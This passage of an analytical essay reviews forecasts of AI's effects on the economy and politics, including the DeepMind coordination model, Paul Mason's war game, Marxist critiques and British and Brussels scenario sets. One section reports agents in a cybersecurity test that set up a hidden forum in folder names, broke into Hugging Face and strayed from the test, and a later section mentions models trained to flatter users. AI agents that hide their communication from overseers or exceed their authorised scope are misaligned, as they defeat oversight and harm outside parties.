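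### Farrell and Shalizi: markets and bureaucracies as earlier machines

The political scientist Henry Farrell criticises both camps in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). He traces AI 2027 to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines would soon surpass people and end the human era in a sudden "Singularity". This origin is weak evidence against the scenario, because an idea from science fiction can still be true. Farrell's view is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he complains that, as computer scientists, they have few specific arguments about what AI will do to society. They mostly want systems that can withstand surprises.

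Farrell builds on the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened and was called the industrial revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, upended people's lives, and left them living under markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, impersonal systems for processing information. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government form reduces a person's life to a few boxes. Both are useful because they leave out almost everything, but leaving so much out can also hurt people.

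Farrell groups language models with these systems because they condense an enormous amount of human writing into something people can query. He and Shalizi, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, suggest that such models may do for culture what markets do for the economy. Farrell also explains slow adoption differently, arguing that new technology requires people to rearrange society and that they fight over how to do it and who should benefit.

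A forecaster studying an office that decides disability benefit claims would usually estimate when the office will buy AI and how many clerks it will then need. Farrell's approach would start with how the office learns about claimants. If claimants send long letters that a model summarises, instead of filling in a form, officials see different facts and overlook different ones. Claimants learn which phrases work, and the ministry changes its rules in response. The number of clerks might stay the same while power moves to whoever chooses the model, or to claimants if they gain the right to have a person read their letters. Mistakes can also grow very large. Farrell mentions the writer Dan Davies's argument that central banks' reliance on a particular set of condensed figures before 2008 helped to bring on the financial crisis.

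Farrell admits that the social sciences are far from ready to do this work. Economics, sociology and political science grew out of nineteenth-century arguments about capitalism and national states, and no comparable discipline exists for AI. His approach therefore yields no dates, growth rates or probabilities, and no event could prove it wrong in its present form. It is very good as a list of things to investigate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the café chain is an early example of the theory he wants, because it predicts when a hierarchy will replace a market.

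### The DeepMind Institute essay: why more intelligence may not be enough

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (October 2026), the economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg offer another explanation for slow change. They argue that the economy will change most when AI agents learn to coordinate, which may happen after they become skilled at individual tasks. The essay is based on the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, in which firms compete and a firm's output depends on its members' competence and how well they work together.

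In the model, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. The weaker skill limits each person, so a coder working alone has an overall competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its overall competence is also 5. An AI that scored 4 at everything would beat any of these people alone but would lose to the team. Copying the AI wouldn't help, because every copy would have the same weaknesses. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested 100 people in six fields, and that pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs.

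Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Each extra worker lets a firm divide its work more finely and build on more colleagues' output, but takes up some of everyone's attention. In the model's simplest version, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score.

| Coordination score | Best size of firm |
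|---|---|
| 0.75 (the model's coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 16 |
| 0.97 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Doubling everyone's competence doubles output but leaves the best firm size unchanged. When coordination is near 1, however, a small improvement in it has an enormous effect. Above the threshold of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a few huge firms staffed by AI can suddenly displace many small ones, even if no single agent has become more skilled.

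Imas considers this one reason why the economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged" although agents have improved exponentially. The evidence on coordination is mixed. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, teams of AI agents have failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks in some tests, often because they lose information when they hand work over. According to Infobae, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an open mathematical problem in 2026, and its researcher Noam Brown gave the number of agents less than a tenth of the credit for the result. Yet during a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that nobody had organised improvised a hidden forum by writing messages in folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also got in each other's way and strayed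 from the test.

### Whether coordinated AI could remove the limit

Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to reorganise firms full of people. A new firm made up of AI agents would have nothing to reorganise. The agents could pass one another their complete work without summarising it, and they would have no careers to protect. If agents cross the coordination threshold, AI might spread without existing companies adapting, because new firms could replace them. This is the most serious economic challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will slow AI down.

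Coordinated AI would leave the limits outside the firm in place. Suppose a drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and official review. If AI eliminated the laboratory work, patients would still wait eight years. An AI company in health care would need licences, insurance and hospitals willing to deal with it. A software company needs few of these, so coordinated AI could transform software in a few years while hospitals changed slowly.

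Politicians can loosen or remove limits that are external to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits should stay there, where better technical design cannot remove them, but the owners of large AI firms would have a reason to lobby for quicker approvals and weaker liability, and the money to do it. Carvalho's tail risk begins with looser laws of this kind.

In the DeepMind model, firms only break even, however large they become, because a competitor could enter as soon as they raised their prices. Such easy entry is doubtful if competitors would first need billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the model's numerical example, people who only coordinate lose their jobs once AI crosses the threshold, while some specialists keep theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a larger part of human work. Microsoft is acting on the same expectation for now. In 2026 it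 offered voluntary departure to 60,000 employees because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants those who stay to direct AI agents. If Imas and colleagues are right, these jobs may be temporary.

### Fast AI and a slow economy in 2026

AI's abilities grew quickly in 2026. METR reported in November that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). That length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

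Use grew quickly as well. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object to counting everyone who has tried a chatbot, but revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers seldom keep paying for something they don't use. Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That is about a third of 1 percent of American output, though some of the revenue comes from foreign customers.

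The effect on the economy was much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying boom in share prices. Most data centre spending goes on imports. The 0.3 percent comes from building the data centres, so it would be there even if they proved useless once finished. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

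These figures fit the normal technology view well, but they also fit competing forecasts. Imas and colleagues expect little visible change until agents can coordinate. Nearly all the differences between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios appear after 2027. In AI 2027, the intelligence explosion happens before AI has changed most of the economy. Weak productivity growth in 2026 therefore can't confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though a year or two of strong growth would count against it.

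Past economic forecasts don't help much either. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, found very few that allowed for powerful AI. Two well-known academic estimates put the gain at 0.06 and 1 percent a year, but effectively assumed that AI would not improve.

Hiring may give an earlier signal than GDP. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. In studies reported by Infobae, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by between 7.7 and 19 percent, more than the 4.2 percent fall in starting pay, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. Other causes may have contributed to both declines. Anthropic surveyed 58 American client companies in November. Only two had eliminated one of their own jobs because of AI, but two thirds had slowed hiring. If firms shrink mainly by not replacing people who leave, the change will take years and produce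 few announcements.

Software is a harder case to interpret. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson notes that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. But higher productivity raises total pay only if customers buy much more software when prices fall. If each programmer produces twice as much and the price of software halves, customers have to buy more than twice as much before programmers as a group earn more.

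### Competition and automated research

Critics of the normal technology view reply that cautious organisations will lose business to faster competitors. If AI-based newcomers began with 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 32 percent after five years and 64 percent after six. That is much faster than electrification, though slower than the crisis in Citrini's scenario.

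Competition can also spread AI without making anyone richer. Narayanan and Kapoor point to law, where productivity gains tend to lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the court has ten times as much to read. Heavy spending on AI could then coexist with weak productivity figures for years.

AI companies are the biggest difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals, courts or farms. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Original research is harder for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent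 human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

In their guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That judgement looks much weaker a year later. They also argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. They were turning their AI agent leaderboard into a warning system for thresholds that could transform an industry, and planned to publish a book in 2027. They said the world in 2027 would be much like 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because people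 and politics could still lead to very different futures.

Their argument about obstacles is stronger for economic growth than for danger. An AI company that automates its research still depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and still has to get its products to customers. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, which would give institutions time to respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. They harmed another company even though no customer had bought them and no organisation had changed how it worked to accommodate them.

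## Paul Mason's simulation and the socialist argument

Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and regulators to slow AI down, while the British journalist Paul Mason expects people to fight over it. His *Will AI kill capitalism?* (2026) describes a war game about Britain that he ran tens of thousands of times. None of the starting values he tried produced a stable capitalism by 2060.

Mason built the game because he was frustrated that economists' scenarios rarely consider the social struggles that rapid automation might cause. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which he cites, do leave politics out, but the complaint is less fair to the field as a whole. Protesters blockade the AI companies in Citrini's memo, and Jedlička expects upheaval before the machines arrive. The economist Paul Krugman doubts that the AI boom will cause mass unemployment, but his *AI, Rising Inequality and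 Rising Oligarchy* still links a falling labour share to social unrest and threats to democracy. Mason goes further than most by making the outcome of his game depend on the struggle.

### Five factions and six electoral cycles

The five factions are the state, the workers, the American AI giants, China, and "legacy capital", meaning existing British businesses such as Tesco and the high-street banks. China wants to flood Europe with cheap goods and open-source AI to increase its own power. In each of six electoral cycles, a faction can try to coexist with the others or make a drastic move, such as banning companies from owning AI, banning Chinese software, or calling a mass strike while unions are still strong enough. Factions bear grudges and remember what failed last time.

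If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 percent of the electorate, the state has to ally either with British companies against the American giants or with the American giants against British companies. Mason reasons that when wages collapse, corporation tax is the government's only remaining source of revenue.

People played the game slowly, and a computer played it many times using the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a process with random elements and counts how often each result occurs. When the state stayed democratic and needed votes, it almost always sided with British business and workers against the Americans. This left Britain with second-rate AI and companies less productive than American ones. In "a large number of instances" Britain also became post-capitalist.

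The choice of allies is easier to assess than the end of capitalism. Suppose American AI would raise British output by 8 percent but its suppliers charged 6 percent of output for it, while weaker British AI would raise output by 4 percent and all the income would stay in Britain. Britain would gain 2 percent from American AI and 4 percent from its own. Competition from cheap Chinese models could push the American charge below 4 percent, in which case Britain would do better to buy American.

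Mason says that in all of Anthropic's success scenarios, vast economic rents flow from the other G7 countries to the United States. But Korinek and colleagues model only the American economy and assume that AI sells at cost. Mason added the rents himself and needs to defend them, because without them a British government has much less reason to start this confrontation.

The factions are also rather broad. Krugman warns against assuming a simple contest between workers and capitalists, since neither group is uniform. Mason divides capital into British and American but treats workers as one player. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, office workers' wages fall while builders' wages rise by a third, so a strike against AI might split the unions.

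### What the OBR's scenario contains

Mason begins with a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official body for examining the sustainability of the public finances. In the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76, and profits rise by the same amount. GDP is the same as in the baseline. The average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so the government loses 9.2 percent of GDP (20 × 0.46) in tax on wages and gains 5.4 percent (20 × 0.27) in tax on profits. The net loss of 3.8 percent of GDP leaves total tax at a little under 35 percent of GDP instead of 38.

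Mason describes this as cratering tax receipts and mass unemployment. The OBR calls the scenario "highly stylised" and attributes the fall in wages to fewer jobs, weaker bargaining power or both, so most people could keep their jobs on lower pay. Mason also understates the OBR's highest estimate of the productivity gain from AI, giving it as 0.8 percent over ten years. The OBR's figure is up to 0.8 percentage points a year, or about 8 percent over the decade, and its central estimate is 0.2 points a year.

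These numbers don't support the reasoning behind the 40 percent rule. Even in 2075–76, taxes on wages would raise about 9 percent of GDP, and VAT, Britain's main consumption tax, raises another 7.5 percent in the baseline. The government would need new revenue equal to about half of what VAT raises. That would be unpopular, but the government would still have large sources of revenue besides corporation tax.

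Mason's worry about American companies has better support. If they booked all the extra profit abroad, Britain would lose the full 9.2 percent, and the OBR lists gains accruing offshore among the risks.

Britain has a larger fiscal problem that doesn't depend on AI. In the OBR's baseline, an ageing population and rising health costs raise spending before interest from 40 to 49 percent of GDP, while revenue stays near 41. A simulated state with those finances would be in trouble in most runs whatever happened to wages. Mason could check this by running the game with AI switched off. If capitalism still did not survive, we could learn little about AI from the result.

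### How the rules can decide the result

The game's rules and code do not appear to be public. Mason does not give the probabilities he used, the definition of "stable", or the number of runs that ended in each outcome. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the result comes from AI and how much from the game's design.

A much simpler game shows how strongly design can affect the outcome. Suppose a country starts in "stable capitalism" and has a 30 percent chance of leaving it in each cycle, with no way back. After six cycles, only 0.7^6, or about 12 percent, of runs are still there. Several small risks can produce that 30 percent. If each of five factions has a 7 percent chance of making a move that ends stability, the chance that at least one does so is about 30 percent.

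Now give the country a 30 percent chance per cycle of becoming stable again:

| Chance of leaving in each cycle | Still stable after six cycles, no way back | Stable after six cycles, 30% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 76% |
| 30% | 12% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 38% |

Running the simulation tens of thousands of times cannot show whether 30 percent is a sensible number for Britain. With 10,000 runs, the 12 percent would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but only as a measure of what the rules imply.

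Mason's result is more extreme than this illustration, in which a 12 percent chance of leaving would still produce more than a thousand stable runs out of 10,000. If he means that practically none survived, either the chance of leaving would have to be about 78 percent in every cycle or the rules make survival impossible. He may only mean that stability was never the usual outcome. Publishing the counts would show which he means.

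British history suggests that the game should include a way back to capitalism. The government nationalised the steel industry in 1951, sold most of it within a few years, renationalised it in 1967 and privatised it again in 1988. Mason's own account of capitalism includes larger recoveries. In *The Free Machine*, a review of Mason's 2015 book, Lucas writes that Mason divides capitalist history between 1790 and 2008 into four long waves, each with an upswing, a crisis and a downturn. Capitalism changed during the first three downturns but survived them. If it cannot survive another in the game, Mason needs to explain why this one is different.

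The available moves also affect the outcome. Players who can ban corporate ownership of AI will sometimes do it, particularly if compromise would make the game dull. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* discusses this tension between realism and enjoyment in an earlier game with teams for "Capital" and "The Public". Its designer considered simply letting the simulation run, which felt more scientific, but wanted a way to win so that people would enjoy playing. The designer also disliked having such different groups follow the same rules and act at the same speed. Mason's game may share that fault, since a stock market can react in a day and a union may need months to organise a ballot.

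Memory can make conflict permanent if players hold grudges, but it can also help them learn to cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the winning strategy cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Mason could test all of this by starting the game in 1945, with the unions, companies and foreign powers of the time. If the game could not reproduce the three decades of fairly stable British capitalism that followed, there would be little reason to trust its results for 2060.

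### What counts as post-capitalist

"Not stable capitalism" could mean that Britain becomes a dictatorship, a dependency of American companies, a country that goes from crisis to crisis, or the society Mason hopes for. Even his most common result, a state that shields British firms from American competitors, is hard to classify, because it still has private owners, wages and profits. Post-war Britain kept controls on moving money abroad until 1979, and few people thought it had stopped being capitalist.

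Mason comes closest to a definition in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, which he wrote a year before the war game. He wants to separate income from work, shorten working hours, expand free time and non-market exchange, and weaken the property rights of people who own information. He distinguishes this from communism because he does not want state ownership and central control to replace the market.

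Some of these changes are compatible with capitalism. Britain could abolish software patents and copyright and adopt a three-day week while private investors still owned the land, factories and data centres. The decisive change in Mason's programme is separating income from work, because most people would then no longer depend on wages. Full automation could also do that, with a few families owning everything and most people living on a basic income. Mason would hate that outcome, but it would also be post-capitalist in Marx's sense. A simulation that shows only that capitalism ends could not distinguish it from the outcome Mason wants.

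### Marx, free information and expensive machines

Mason takes part of his argument from a notebook that Marx wrote in 1858 and never published. Marx saw a contradiction in that firms compete by reducing the labour time in each product while the economy still measures value by labour time. Once production depends mostly on science and shared knowledge, which he called the "general intellect", hours of work no longer make sense as a measure of wealth. On Mason's reading, Marx imagined machines that cost nothing to make and thought this would "blow capitalism sky high". Mason acknowledges that Marx dropped the idea while writing *Capital*.

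In his 2015 book *Postcapitalism*, Mason combined this with more recent economics. Paul Romer had pointed out that everybody can use the same information at once, unlike a cheeseburger. Copies cost very little, so a song or an engine design should be almost free unless a monopoly keeps the price up. Kenneth Arrow had described intellectual property as a way of making information artificially scarce. Mason concluded that society should reward creators and then treat what they made as a public good. The book predicted a gradual move towards less work and more exchange outside the market. He now thinks AI has made the choice all-or-nothing, because AI companies are trying to monopolise all the information people have ever produced.

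A trained AI model fits the theory in one respect, because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy. But running it takes chips and electricity, and two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Suppose a company charges $10 for work that costs $2 in computing. If the government abolished the company's property rights in the model, competition might push the price down to $2. Customers would save $8, and the data centre's owner would still be in business.

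American companies that use Chinese open-weight models are already partly in this position, since they get the model free but still have to buy or rent the machines. AI data centres are among the most expensive machines ever built. Mason's argument is therefore stronger against high software profits than against private ownership in general, and he would need a separate plan for the data centres.

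### AI investment as a symptom of crisis

Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), uses a different part of Marx. He argues that investors are pouring money into AI because older industries no longer offer them enough profit, and that AI probably won't rescue them. The theory starts from Marx's formula for the rate of profit:

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

Here c is spending on machines and materials, v is spending on wages, and s is surplus value, the value workers add beyond their wages. If firms spend 50 on machines and 50 on wages and get a surplus of 50, their rate of profit is 50 percent. If competition then makes them all raise their spending on machines to 150 while wages and surplus stay the same, the rate falls to 25 percent. In Marx's theory, machines cannot make up the difference because only labour creates surplus value.

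AI companies spend enormous sums on machines and employ relatively few people. By Timcke's figures, training a leading model cost about $5 million in 2020 and about $100 million in 2023, and the next generation might cost between $500 million and $1 billion. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when its annual revenue was $12 billion. Timcke also draws on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who found that the Dutch and British turned from production to finance as their power declined. On this view AI may belong to an American "hegemonic autumn", but Timcke admits that the case is ambiguous because data centres are physical investment as well as speculation.

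The leading AI companies had not published audited accounts, and Mason presents their costs as consistent with Marx's theory rather than as proof of it. The costs are also consistent with a non-Marxist explanation. If too many companies build data centres and compete for the same customers, prices fall towards cost and investors lose money. Most economists would accept that this could happen, even though they would reject the premise that only labour creates surplus value.

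Two of Timcke's claims conflict. He says that a trained model can answer further questions at almost no cost, but also that OpenAI loses money on each request and that the cost of running models uses up revenue. If the second claim is right, computing is a continuing expense and cheaper chips could restore profits. He also cites annual revenue for Anthropic of $5 billion in one place and $47 billion by mid-2026 in another, so revenue that looked fragile grew about ninefold, though it could still fall short of costs.

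Mason has made a similar argument. In *The artificial intelligence bubble, the debt crisis and the threat of war* (2025) he linked the rush into AI to the "moribund" capitalism that followed the 2008 crash, and a month later he thought a "spectacular liquidation" was likely before AGI arrived. Instead, by his own account, Anthropic went public in November 2026 at close to $2 trillion. A crash may still come, but in his crisis argument the AI companies earn too little to justify their share prices, while in his war game they earn so much that the British state has to resist them. Both could happen if a crash came first and the survivors then became very profitable, as happened with the internet.

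Other socialists disagree about the prospects for AGI. Hart-Landsberg, in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, treats the billionaires' belief in imminent AGI as fanciful and concentrates on what they have already won, including tax cuts and subsidies for data centres. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, accepts that there is an AI bubble but thinks the technology is on course for AGI, which would bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic. If Villarreal is right, workers should use their power to strike while employers still need them, but if Hart-Landsberg is right, they have more time, and the main fight is over public money and political influence.

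### Lovely's essay and the Soviet reply

The American journalist Garrison Lovely applied the socialist argument to catastrophic risk. His essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, drew on five months of work and conversations with about three dozen people. It described a conflict between capitalism and humanity. Lovely argued that AGI would be the capitalist's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. Most of the money in AI therefore goes into making it more capable and profitable, he wrote, although many of the people building it think it could end in disaster. He also argued that a dangerous system would be hard to turn off, because by then it might be the most valuable thing in existence, and compared the task to unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

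One reader replied that rival states take the same kinds of risk. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did. It was no more careful, either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. The Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986. The reader added that the Chinese state is eager for progress in AI to increase its security and national power.

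Lovely answered that he had described the world as it is, in which companies lead AI development. He thought a government would be more cautious than a company about automating everyone's job, because it also has to think about stability and popular support. Another reader argued that private ownership would speed up AI development because owners expect to keep the profit, whereas officials in a planned economy could decide to spend a fifth of GDP on computers but would gain little from it personally. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably makes AI advance faster, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system the main issue.

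The Soviet examples prove that a country can be reckless without capitalism. The remaining disagreement is about how much less reckless, or how much slower, AI development would be if nobody could get rich from it, and the Soviet examples cannot settle that.

Lovely has since expanded the argument into a book, *Obsolete*, which its publisher says offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reports that he treats human obsolescence as a political problem created by "a tiny group of people" backed by very rich organisations. He also notes some odd alliances, such as Elon Musk siding with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Such alliances are difficult to represent in a war game where each class or country is a single player.

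### Profit, rivalry and secrecy

Whether a developer delays a new system for safety tests depends partly on who would pay for an accident and partly on what the delay would cost. A developer that cares only about its own losses will test if

s × p × H > D

where H is the harm an accident would do, p is the amount by which testing lowers the chance of one, s is the share of the harm that falls on whoever makes the decision, and D is the cost of delay to them. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and testing lowers its probability from 10 to 2 percent. Testing is then worth $8 billion to society. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

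| Who decides | Share of harm borne | Value of testing to them | Cost of delay to them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company without rivals | 20% | $1.6 billion | $1 billion | Test |
| A company with a close rival | 20% | $1.6 billion | $5 billion | Release |
| The same company, fully liable | 100% | $8 billion | $5 billion | Test |
| A government in an arms race | 100% | $8 billion | $10 billion | Release |
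| Secretive officials without a rival | 5% | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | Release |

Capitalism contributes to the problem when owners keep the profits and other people bear most of the harm. Making companies liable for that harm would help, but only up to a point, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. Competition also gives companies and governments more to lose by delaying. Nationalising a laboratory would not remove that pressure if the government feared a foreign rival, as DeepCent's story in AI 2027 suggests.

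The last row is closer to Chernobyl, a civilian power station that was not part of a race. Soviet officials had little reason to be careful, even with no investors or close rival, because they could hide mistakes and seldom faced the people they had harmed.

Cost-cutting also continues without private ownership. An essay on Schneier on Security describes a medical practice that buys an AI assistant for its doctors. The managers could let each doctor spend more time with patients, or give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The essay attributes that choice to market incentives. But a public hospital with a shrinking budget would be tempted to do the same, even in Britain's health service, which has no shareholders. The essay's example of flattery depends more on the market, because developers train models to please the users whose business they want. A state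 laboratory without customers would have less reason to train models to flatter the public, though it might well train them to flatter ministers.

Profit and national rivalry are hard to separate because companies use the rivalry to pursue profit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War". The Defense Department's requested AI budget had already risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

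China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so the companies did not invent the rivalry. But they profit when officials believe that any delay would be disastrous. In the table's terms, their lobbying can raise the government's estimate of D. A rule that made the companies pay for accidents would not remove their incentive to lobby this way, and neither would a public laboratory that bought its chips and software from them.

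## Why political economy is left out: the explanations tested

Many writers, including Paul Mason, complain that AI forecasts ignore economic conflict, but nobody appears to have counted how many do. Critics usually argue from a few examples, and a fair count would need a sample chosen by someone other than a critic. Not every forecast ignores it. Citrini's memo depends on loan terms, Trammell and Patel discuss tax havens, and Drago and Laine base their argument on what governments need from their citizens.

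Scenarios for policymakers are a useful test because policymakers can change the rules that other forecasters take as given. Two organisations have published their methods along with their scenarios, so readers can see which factors they considered and which they set aside.

### GO-Science's six uncertainties

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published its latest AI scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. It scores each of five futures from 1 to 5 on six factors.

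| Factor, and what a high score means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access: many competitors, cheap and open AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: AI does what its operators intend | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: people and firms use AI for most things | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
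| Labour displacement: AI mostly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation: countries agree on standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Market power affects outcomes in these scenarios. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier many companies compete and good models are free to download. Businesses can adapt these models at little cost, so they use AI more, and criminals can use it more easily too.

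Ownership appears mainly among the scenarios' results. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all the market, most of the profits leave Britain, and a minority of skilled professionals and asset owners take the gains. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and falling wages reduce consumer demand enough to cancel almost all the growth expected from AI. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios had a factor called "Ownership, access and constraints", which the new set renames "Distribution and model access". The new name is more accurate, since the factor measures competition and access but not who holds the shares.

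Who owns an AI supplier would affect who receives its profits, even if the technology and the number of competitors stayed the same. Suppose a British firm replaces an employee who cost £40,000 with an AI service that costs £20,000. The American supplier spends £2,000 of that on computing and keeps £18,000 as profit. If British pension funds owned a tenth of the supplier, £1,800 of the profit would belong to British savers. If a British public fund owned a third, £6,000 would belong to the public.

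GO-Science also leaves out any response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. This is sensible for testing a policy, but it makes the scenarios' picture of Britain strange. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests, populist parties campaign against AI, and AI is the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, the year the scenario's mass layoffs begin. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership, and China has fully nationalised its AI sector.

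### The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, finished its own set, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, in April 2025. It began with 25 candidate factors and kept nine:

- AI agents that can do economically useful work
- AI that makes AI research at least three times faster
- safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- a reliable method of aligning very capable AI
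- an American lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of the rest
- powerful open-weight models
- a state-backed race between the United States and China
- a binding international safety agreement

Each factor is either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into a few stories.

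The Centre considered job loss as a factor but dropped it as "downstream", because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It classed public backlash and a global economic crisis as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effect on AI development or on the chance of a treaty. The Centre wanted factors that vary independently, which is reasonable, but this method assumes that causes run in one direction. If AI causes job losses, job losses cause a backlash and the backlash slows AI, then job loss is upstream as well as downstream. In Citrini's memo, job losses cause most of the later events.

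Market power is again a cause, through the factors for a clear front-runner and for open-weight models. Ownership is not, because the definition of a front-runner treats private companies, government projects and international consortia alike. The Centre includes the front-runner factor partly because a large lead would make it easier for governments to intervene. But a government can dismiss the director of its own laboratory much more easily than it can take control of a private company, whose shareholders could challenge it in court.

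The finished stories in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contain more economics than the list of factors does. They are sorted by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. In "Big AI", investors demand closed systems, and a few firms consolidate control. In one of its endings, "Silicon Blackmail", companies are so dominant that even governments cannot challenge them. In another story, hackers misuse an open model, and small businesses have to buy protection from the industry that released it.

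One of the discarded combinations shows how political economy could change the set. The Centre ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it assumed that AI would not become a top security priority until it could speed up its own development. Yet American technology companies were using fear of China to win contracts and lighter regulation years before AI could do research. By the Centre's definition, a race can start when both governments put more than $10 billion into trying to outpace each other, and successful lobbying might bring that about even with ordinary AI.

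Both organisations therefore considered economic institutions and market power, but they gave less attention to who owns the companies and how workers and voters might respond. People have proposed several explanations for such gaps.

### Specialists cover separate parts

The simplest explanation is that people who study AI and people who study political economy know little about each other's fields. The Centre's list of advisers fits this explanation. They come from organisations such as the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and RAND, and none lists an affiliation with a union, finance ministry or economics department. The Centre deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry, and says it gave priority to technical and governance expertise. GO-Science leaves more detailed work on automation and growth to the government's Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute.

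Economists also split up the subject. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list income distribution and decision-making power as separate items in their research agenda, although each helps determine the other.

Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because people who know both the economics and the politics also write narrow papers. Daron Acemoglu has spent much of his career on how powerful groups shape institutions, yet his *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity without modelling any struggle over the rules. He discusses such struggles in *Power and Progress*, a book he wrote with Simon Johnson, so someone who reads only the paper misses that part of his thinking.

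### Economists and the premise of AGI

Another explanation is that economists do not believe in AGI, so the people best equipped to study its institutions leave the job to others. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. The economist Tom Cunningham's notes describe resistance to the premise of AGI, even though the organisers had asked participants to take it seriously.

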